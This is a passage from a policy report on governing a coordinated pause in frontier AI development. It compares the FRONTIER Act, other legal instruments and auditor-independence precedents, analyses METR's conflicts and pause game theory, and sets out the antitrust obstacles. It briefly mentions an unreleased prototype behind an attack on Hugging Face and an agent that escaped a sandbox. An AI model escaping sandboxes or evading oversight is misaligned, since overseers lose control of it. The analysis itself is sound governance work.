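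A "catastrophic risk" must involve harm on the same scale as in SB 53, and the model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Speeding up AI research is not on the list, although it was one of the four dangers Amodei named in June. The secretary would have to argue that the research was about to lead to one of the listed harms.

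The breadth of the secretary's power depends on the word "imminent", which the FRONTIER Act defines as "present or impending". Read literally, the definition requires only the risk to be present, so the disaster itself could be a year away. That reading would give the secretary broad power over AI development. But a court might well require the disaster itself to be close, which would make the power almost useless for slowing research.

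The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision responds to the June episode. Final orders would have to be public and give reasons. An official could still cite some other ground for restricting a model, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals. The secretary of commerce, whose department imposed the June controls, would make the final decision on orders.

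### Anthropic's leaked draft and the courts

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require evaluators to have a licence. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

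Anthropic's draft is also weaker than Amodei's June proposal, under which the government would act against "unacceptable risks" and would authorise and inspect any private testers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary stops the model first and defends the decision later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until a judge agrees to stop it. If a risk is imminent, even a few days of legal argument could be harmful.

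The best argument for going to court first comes from the US Constitution. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting a model's open release or online access to it would be an "administrative prior restraint", in which an official forbids speech in advance. US courts are very suspicious of such restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof.

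If judges treated AI models like films, Anthropic's draft would face little legal risk, but the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders might not survive a court challenge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, so the comparison with films may not hold. An order that restricts only internal use should be safer either way, because it doesn't stop the company from publishing anything.

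### The powers compared

| Instrument | Who examines | Who can stop a model, and when | How long | Maximum penalty | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Up to 30 days of testing | None | Not restricted |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Nobody | No stop | None | Not restricted |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, for national security | 18 days for Anthropic | Fines and prison | Poorly suited |
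| White House Accord | Company staff and an outside auditor | The company | Company decides | None | Covered by company controls |
| EU AI Act | European Commission or its experts | The Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Disputed |
| SB 53 (California) | No government examiner | Nobody | No stop | $1 million per violation | Risk summaries only |
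| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | No government examiner | Nobody | No stop | $3 million for repeat violations | No power to restrict |
| Amodei's June proposal | An agency or authorised private testers | The government, if risks are unacceptable | No limit given | None given | Not included |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | Secretary of commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | $10 million a day per violation; 10 years in prison | Covered |

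### Gaps that recur

Most of these instruments let somebody test a model but leave the decision to release it with the developer. This can still work when a bad result would embarrass the company or worry its customers, but it works badly when the public has never heard of the model or the results are secret, as the NSA's are. Even under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose safeguards an IVO found inadequate could legally release the model immediately, unless the department's rules required a correction or the secretary issued an order.

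Assessments can take longer than the deadlines allow. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic's acceleration, and the June order gives the government 30 days. Government testers could do narrower work faster, but if they find something worrying on day 29, they can only ask the developer to wait. An order under the FRONTIER Act can be renewed, but the secretary has to prove the danger again every 90 days, and the ban lapses if officials are slow or undecided. Expiry dates also protect companies from a government that wants to keep them off the market indefinitely to benefit its friends. An aviation-style rule avoids the deadline by making the developer prove safety, but it gives officials much more power to delay.

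The widest gap concerns internal use. The 30-day testing period would never have begun for the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and California would have received at most a summary of risks. The FRONTIER Act would have let the secretary shut the prototype down if the risk met its definition of catastrophe. But OpenAI's security leaders did not understand what was happening until 19 July, so the secretary would have needed an IVO inside the company to find out in time.

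A pause meant to slow AI research faces a further obstacle, because no instrument in the table contains a waiting period like Amodei's, which requires no finding of danger. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but a secretary would have to declare an emergency before using it to impose a routine 60-day wait.

### Federal override of state law

Congress can let states set stricter rules than the federal ones or bar them from doing so. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: what developers must disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. State attorneys general could still receive federal reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

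The word "new" is unclear. It might exempt SB 53, which was already in force when Obernolte introduced the bill, or it might cover any state duty that federal law doesn't also impose. On the second reading, the override would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish the frameworks that federal law requires. For up to a year, California might be unable to enforce its framework rule, or any pause written into a framework, and no federal requirement would replace it.

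The three areas do not obviously include a state law that bans the release of a dangerous model, like the one New York dropped. They also do not mention whistleblower protection. A state might therefore keep the power to forbid a release but lose the power to require the disclosures it would use to decide when to do so.

Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, because a developer can't train a different model for each state. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups instead asked Congress to set a national minimum that states could exceed. They also asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company said the wording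 was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

### Congress after the November elections

Neither chamber came close to passing such a law before the elections. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. It would also have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm.

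Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, and Trump still opposed regulation. By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

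In November, Democrats won both houses by wide margins. They take control in January 2027, when every bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse, including the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte or another member would have to reintroduce it, and Democratic committee chairs would decide whether it got a hearing. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before the elections.

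Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. He has resisted new rules for AI, but his administration has shown that it wants a say in which models reach the public. A law that gave his commerce secretary clear power to stop a model might appeal to him more than one that created a new regulator. Democrats who objected to how the administration used its power in June would probably ask for earlier review by the courts. The two sides would also have to agree on how much state law to override.

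## Keeping the verifier independent

An official with the power to stop a model's deployment will usually have to rely on a verifier's report, and the verifier may have reasons to soften it. The company chooses the verifier, pays it or gives it access, and may read the report before anyone else. The verifier hopes the company will invite it back, and a critical report makes that less likely. Even without bribery, strict verifiers lose work if companies prefer lenient ones.

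Suppose future work with a company is worth V to an evaluator, and an honest but unfavourable report lowers the chance of getting that work by q. Honesty then costs the evaluator qV on average. If somebody catches a false report with probability d, and being caught costs the evaluator L, a false report costs dL. The evaluator gains by shading its report when

qV > dL.

If an evaluator has a 40% chance (q) of losing $5 million in future business (V) by reporting honestly, honesty costs it $2 million on average. If a false report has a 10% chance (d) of being caught, and being caught would cost the evaluator $10 million (L), lying costs only $1 million on average. A reformer can lower q by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company, or raise d by having someone else repeat the evaluator's measurements. For a non-profit, V may be access to models and data it can't get elsewhere, rather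 than money.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on such reforms comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hired and paid. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, should have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

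The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

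Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, the old system overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. The reforms reduced that overstatement by 23 points, or about 80%.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished hardest, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The size of the fall depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

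Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one. The old system's false reports therefore came largely from its incentives, not from a shortage of honest auditors. Similarly, an AI company may be right that its evaluators are honest and still have an arrangement that encourages false reports.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks.

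Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because two competent people measuring the same chimney should get similar answers. Cotra's objection implies that two honest teams might disagree about the risk of losing control of an AI. A second team could still recheck the factual records of a pause. Gujarat's regulator also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. A truthful report on an AI company will have less effect if no official can act on it.

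### Examiners inside banks

Bank examiners are more independent than the embedded evaluators Anthropic compares to them. The law entitles examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to see a bank's records, and the bank can't send them away. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, but it sets those fees by a published formula, so individual examiners don't negotiate them.

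Even with these powers, it matters whom an examiner works for. State and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, and in 2014 the economists Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation to compare them. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The difference was related to how much weight each regulator gave to the local economy. The economists found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

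Stationing examiners inside a bank also has limits. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 110 examiners worked at the bank, but none in that office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of reports to the OCC, and that examiners had not followed up on the missing data or on repeated breaches of risk limits. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners found many of the problems, and 31 supervisory findings were still open when the bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

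Daily contact can also lead to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. David Beim of Columbia University reviewed the New York Fed's culture in 2009 and found that examiners often deferred to the banks. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks.

AI evaluators are likely to face the same problems with much less authority. An evaluator could easily miss a project like the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, as the examiners at JPMorgan missed the investment office. Rotating staff between companies would limit how familiar they become with each one, but it would also waste the months they spend learning how each company's systems work.

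### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it can't hire enough engineers to check every component. On the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and paid the engineers who acted for the FAA. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and it did so in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

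An investigation by a House of Representatives committee showed how the delegation failed. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Several engineers acting for the FAA knew this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the engineers in this role who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Since 2020, the law has required the FAA to approve these engineers individually and has penalised managers who interfere with them.

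Delegation doesn't always fail. Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA used it. But aviation has independent crash investigators and many years of accident data to help reveal bad certifications, and AI has little of either.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's own risk team, not METR. The case is still a warning for governments, because the FAA had full legal power to refuse the aircraft a certificate but depended on Boeing for much of its knowledge. An agency with power over frontier models but too few experts of its own would be in the same position.

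### FINRA's record

Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA examines them and can fine them or bar individuals from the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work, but a firm can't choose a more lenient examiner or withhold payment from a strict one.

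FINRA's record is mixed. Its public database of brokers' disciplinary histories is good enough for outsiders to study the industry. The economists Egan, Matvos and Seru used it to find that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA also missed Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. A 2009 review for its board found that staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. They did not pursue the warnings, partly because they were unsure whether the certificates of deposit he sold counted as securities. An AI standards body could similarly fail to pursue warnings about a dangerous model if the model fell below its compute threshold.

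FINRA's arrangement would also be harder to copy with so few companies. No single broker supplies much of FINRA's budget, but if five developers funded an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its income. There is also a legal limit, since a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that wanted to shut a developer out of the market would probably need a government agency's backing too.

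### Gyges's case against METR

The same tests apply to METR. In September, Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators that companies should embed. Gyges (2026) replied within days, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company.

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers METR's personal connections the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too under the same rules.

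METR deserves credit for publishing this, and most people who understand frontier models have friends at the companies that build them. But disclosing a conflict does not remove it. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* and doubts that the field passes it. People move between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and some of the charities' donors also invest in the companies. He asks how the public would regard a similar arrangement in the oil industry.

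A follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), reports that an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and links to METR's own disclosures. On the standard checklist, METR had to state only whether anyone on the team was also working for the company, so it could truthfully answer no. A US government employee negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of official matters that affect it. METR would have done better to apply that rule than to rely on disclosure.

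#### Money and staff

METR has stricter funding rules than many evaluators. It takes no money from AI companies and bars donations from frontier companies' employees. Transluce allows such donations under its *Independence and Transparency Policy* but discloses them. In 2025, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI employees 6%.

But METR does accept free tokens, which the companies normally sell, for its engineering and general research as well as for evaluations. Gyges estimates that the tokens are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also links METR to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme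 that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

This link is indirect, and METR has other supporters, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Still, METR's published ban covers companies and their employees but not the companies' investors, who also gain if a model goes on sale. The tokens are easier to deal with. METR's *Updates* report that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It could probably pay for a good part of its tokens, and would then have less to lose by offending a supplier.

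Gyges's objection about staff is weaker than it looks. METR has about 35 employees, six of whom now have access inside Anthropic, a company with thousands. Even if Anthropic had 10,000 employees, that would be one METR employee for every 1,700. JPMorgan had about one examiner for every 2,400 of its roughly 260,000 employees in 2012. Headcounts understate how much there is to check, since AI agents now do a lot of the work at Anthropic, but METR uses agents too. The new $71 million should also help, since it would pay for about 140 person-years of work at an assumed cost of $500,000 per person per year.

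#### Access that Anthropic can withdraw

METR's lack of legal authority may be the most important problem, though Gyges ranks it as the least. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, so Anthropic can end the arrangement or change its terms. Those terms have varied a great deal within a few months.

| METR's work | Anthropic's control over the published text |
|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, published in October | Could veto publication or redact anything |
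| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November | Could review and edit the summary before METR approved it |
| Assessment of AI research, published in November | Could redact any non-public information |
| Future work under the October terms | Can redact only within narrow categories, with no veto |

Anthropic does not seem to have abused its veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, none to the conclusions. In the Mythos case, METR (2026) wrote the first draft and signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's own system card. But a veto can do damage unnoticed, because readers never see a report that the company has blocked. The October terms are much better in this respect.

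METR publicly disputed some of Anthropic's claims in its reviews of the February and August risk reports, even though it depended on the company's goodwill. It also used its right to disclose redactions. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would have avoided these disputes.

Gyges's "no" is therefore too strong for what METR does now, which is to correct Anthropic's claims and tell the public what it can. But METR agreed in both reviews that the risk was low, so neither review gave Anthropic a reason to hold back a model. Nobody knows whether the arrangement would survive a review that did, particularly if a rival was about to release a similar model.

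### Which remedies would help

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave | Evidence or precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The company could no longer choose a lenient one | Personal ties; pressure from the whole industry | Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Pooled fees | A harsh report would not cost the auditor its pay | Dependence on free tokens and access | Gujarat; FINRA and the OCC |
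| Bans on equity | The auditor would not gain from a higher share price | Fees, friendships and hopes of a job | Financial auditing |
| Limits on moving between jobs | Less reason to please a future employer | Ties formed earlier | One-year ban for senior US bank examiners |
| Access guaranteed by law | The company could not throw the auditor out | Poor judgement; not knowing where to look | Bank examination |

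Assignment and pooled fees have the best evidence behind them, and they work best together. Anthropic already pays Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The cost should not be an obstacle. Even at $5 million a year per company, continuous audits of five developers would cost $25 million a year, and a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.01% of that revenue.

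Finding enough auditors is harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but perhaps only a few organisations could examine a frontier developer in depth. If the developers jointly controlled the list of evaluators, an evaluator would still have a reason not to offend any of them. A government agency should therefore keep the list and assign the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would leave each developer to hire its own IVO, the same arrangement that rewarded leniency under the old Gujarat system.

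A ban on equity imposes little burden and keeps little expertise out of the field. Anthropic already says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The ban should also cover equity ties between evaluators and the company's rivals. OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, as an embedded assessor in November, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that under AEF-1, a standard written by a group of evaluators, Goodfire would have to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but could still do the work. He found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

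Limits on changing jobs involve a harder trade-off. AEF-1 covers current employment but not recent jobs or pending offers, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One contributor to METR's report on four companies had previously worked at OpenAI, one of the four, but the report's checklist did not mention this. Disclosure over four years would be easy, but a four-year ban on working for an evaluator would exclude many of the people who know how these companies operate, and the study of bank examiners gives little reason to think that hopes of a job are the main cause of leniency. A better rule would take evaluators off a project as soon as job talks began and make them wait a year before joining a company they had assessed. Former employees could still advise on reviews of their old company but not decide the conclusions. The American Heart Association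 and the American College of Cardiology have a similar rule for experts with relevant financial ties, who may discuss a clinical guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

None of these measures helps if the company can end the evaluation at will. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's first evaluations as informal pilots and called for formal arrangements with commitments on access. A contract could give an evaluator a fixed term and require the company to publish its reasons for ending that term early. A law could go further. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would fine a developer for each day it refused to give an IVO access. Congress could also have the government assign the IVO, so that a developer could neither choose its examiner nor refuse one.

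## Getting rivals to pause together

Even a fully independent verifier can only report whether a company is pausing. The company still has to choose to pause, and its choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do and on what happens to a company that cheats.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. In each pair of numbers below, A's payoff comes first. The payoffs represent everything a company cares about, including profit and safety.

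| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B pauses, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by pausing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B races for the same reason. Each ends up with 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

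Now suppose both companies promise to pause, a verifier catches a cheat with probability d, and a cheat who gets caught loses F. Racing while the other company pauses then pays 4 − dF on average, so keeping the promise pays better when

3 > 4 − dF, or dF > 1.

The less likely detection is, the larger the penalty F has to be. A verifier whose weekly checks each have a 5% chance of catching a breach has a 43% chance of catching one during a 75-day pause, so F has to exceed 2.3. In a 14-day pause the chance is 10%, so F has to be about 10.

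The fines in the FRONTIER Act look small by this test. With a 43% chance of detection, the expected fine for a single violation lasting 75 days is at most about $320 million. A lead over every rival could easily be worth more.

A penalty just above the minimum may be enough to keep a pause going but not to start one. If the penalty also applies when both companies race, each gets a payoff of 2 − dF, which is better than pausing alone as long as dF is below 2. When dF is between 1 and 2, each company's best choice is to do what it expects its rival to do.

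Rivals can also punish a cheat by ending their own pause. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over eleven weeks, and each company ends its pause as soon as the verifier catches the other cheating. If each weekly check has a 20% chance of catching a cheat, the cheat races alone for 4.6 weeks on average and gets about 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by pausing. At 5% per check, it races alone for 8.6 weeks on average and gets about 3.6. Good checks could therefore deter cheating without a fine, although this calculation ignores any lasting head start, and a false alarm could end a pause that both companies were keeping.

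### When assurance is enough

Racing alone may be worth less than 4 to a company that fears losing control of what it builds, or expects customers and governments to turn against it. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, a company whose rival pauses does better by pausing too, which is worth 3. When both pause, neither has a reason to cheat, so they need no penalty.

They still need confidence in each other, because pausing alone pays nothing. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, A should pause when

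3q > 2.5q + 2(1 − q), or q > 0.8.

Game theorists call the problem of getting rivals to pause together an assurance game. A company that is only 70% sure its rival will pause would still race, and a verifier helps by making the company more confident that its rival will pause.

Anthropic's statements suggest an assurance game. In a June 2026 essay, its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that it expected the company "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this statement and the institute's reason for not pausing alone, that doing so "would change who the front-runner is". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar point in September, saying that pacing has significant costs but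 is well worth them.

Statements like these are weak evidence, though. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to pause, and promising to join them is an easy way to encourage that. Letting outside evaluators in is better evidence because it would make cheating harder. Felstead also suggests why the temptation to race may be real. Each company may believe that it is more careful than the others and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead. It would be prudent to design a pause for the prisoner's dilemma, since the checks and penalties would do little harm if the companies turned out to need only assurance.

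### What the companies did after endorsing pacing

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips the others train on, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

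| Leader | Position in September | What the company or its leader did next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed pacing | Let in embedded evaluators; later delayed training, held back general releases and adopted a 14-day research wait |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | Backed the FRONTIER Act; put off going public; paused training after an agent escaped a sandbox; proposed capability limits |
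| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed | Discussed a standards body with Anthropic and OpenAI; kept releasing new models |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Agreed | Proposed that rivals test one another's models |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Disagreed | Signed the White House Accord |

Google DeepMind's behaviour contrasts most clearly with Anthropic's. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's progress to AI self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

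All four releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they were not a response to it. Anthropic had also released new models that autumn, and releases are a poor measure of how fast a company is doing research. But these four show that two months of public agreement had not led Google DeepMind to hold back its products. In either game, a company that did not expect its rivals to pause would keep releasing products.

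Anthropic's choice suggests that pausing briefly without rivals hurts a developer less than the game assumes. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the pause, to $98.85, a week after dipping below their $83 offering price. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged that six weeks would not matter much. They might react differently to a six-month delay.

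Amodei thinks a company acting alone can also change what its rivals want. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit embedded evaluators fits this account. But Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

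### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

US antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to promise one another to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

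A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". But in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football, because sports leagues can't exist without some agreement between competitors. AI companies would have a weaker case for needing to cooperate, since they can build models without any such agreement, but they could argue that none of them can prevent a catastrophe by pausing alone.

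The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead lists commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and consequences for breaking the deal. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials did not. He thinks the prospect of years in court could deter companies from cooperation that a judge would eventually allow.

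### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei acknowledged this problem in his September essay. He asked the US government to mediate talks between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation". A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

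On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products in federal court in California. They argue in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes the subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of all paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint uses no leaked documents because it alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent.

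The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This concession is sensible because US law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together.

The plaintiffs' hardest task will probably be to show that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest they agreed on it. The chief executives endorsed slowing down but did not say when, for how long or by how much, and Google DeepMind's releases hardly look like those of a company that had agreed to slow down. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is the plaintiffs' best evidence, if that work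 turns out to have covered the pace of development and not just safety tests. Altman's statement that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" also helps them, because they accuse the companies of agreeing to move more slowly than they would have under competition.

### Exemption or guidance

Congress could remove the antitrust risk by passing an exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would exempt AI companies when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage. An exemption for sharing information would make it legally safer for companies to discuss a dangerous test result, but it is not clear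 that either this or Amodei's waiver for "conversations" would allow them to agree on a pause in response.

AI companies' request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown has met strong opposition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for it. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

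Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gives their answers without names or a count. Several suggested that companies describe a plan to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission and ask whether the agency would object. Guidance is also easier to correct than a statute. One expert said that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought that officials should not weigh safety against competition at all, because they lack the expertise and *Professional Engineers* may forbid it.

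In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, which already gave them a reason to write such guidance. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told them that collaboration on AI can benefit consumers. It recommended that they still ask whether a particular project restricts output or suppresses innovation, and a joint pause on new models would come close to doing both.

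Guidance would protect companies much less than an exemption, because an agency's statement that it won't sue doesn't bind a state or a private plaintiff. A favourable letter would not have prevented *Buist*, for example. Guidance would therefore help most with joint testing and shared research, which are easier to defend. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he believes companies already have more room for such work than one would think from the argument over a waiver.

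### Pausing without a direct agreement

The four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing carry very different legal risks, and Felstead compares them.

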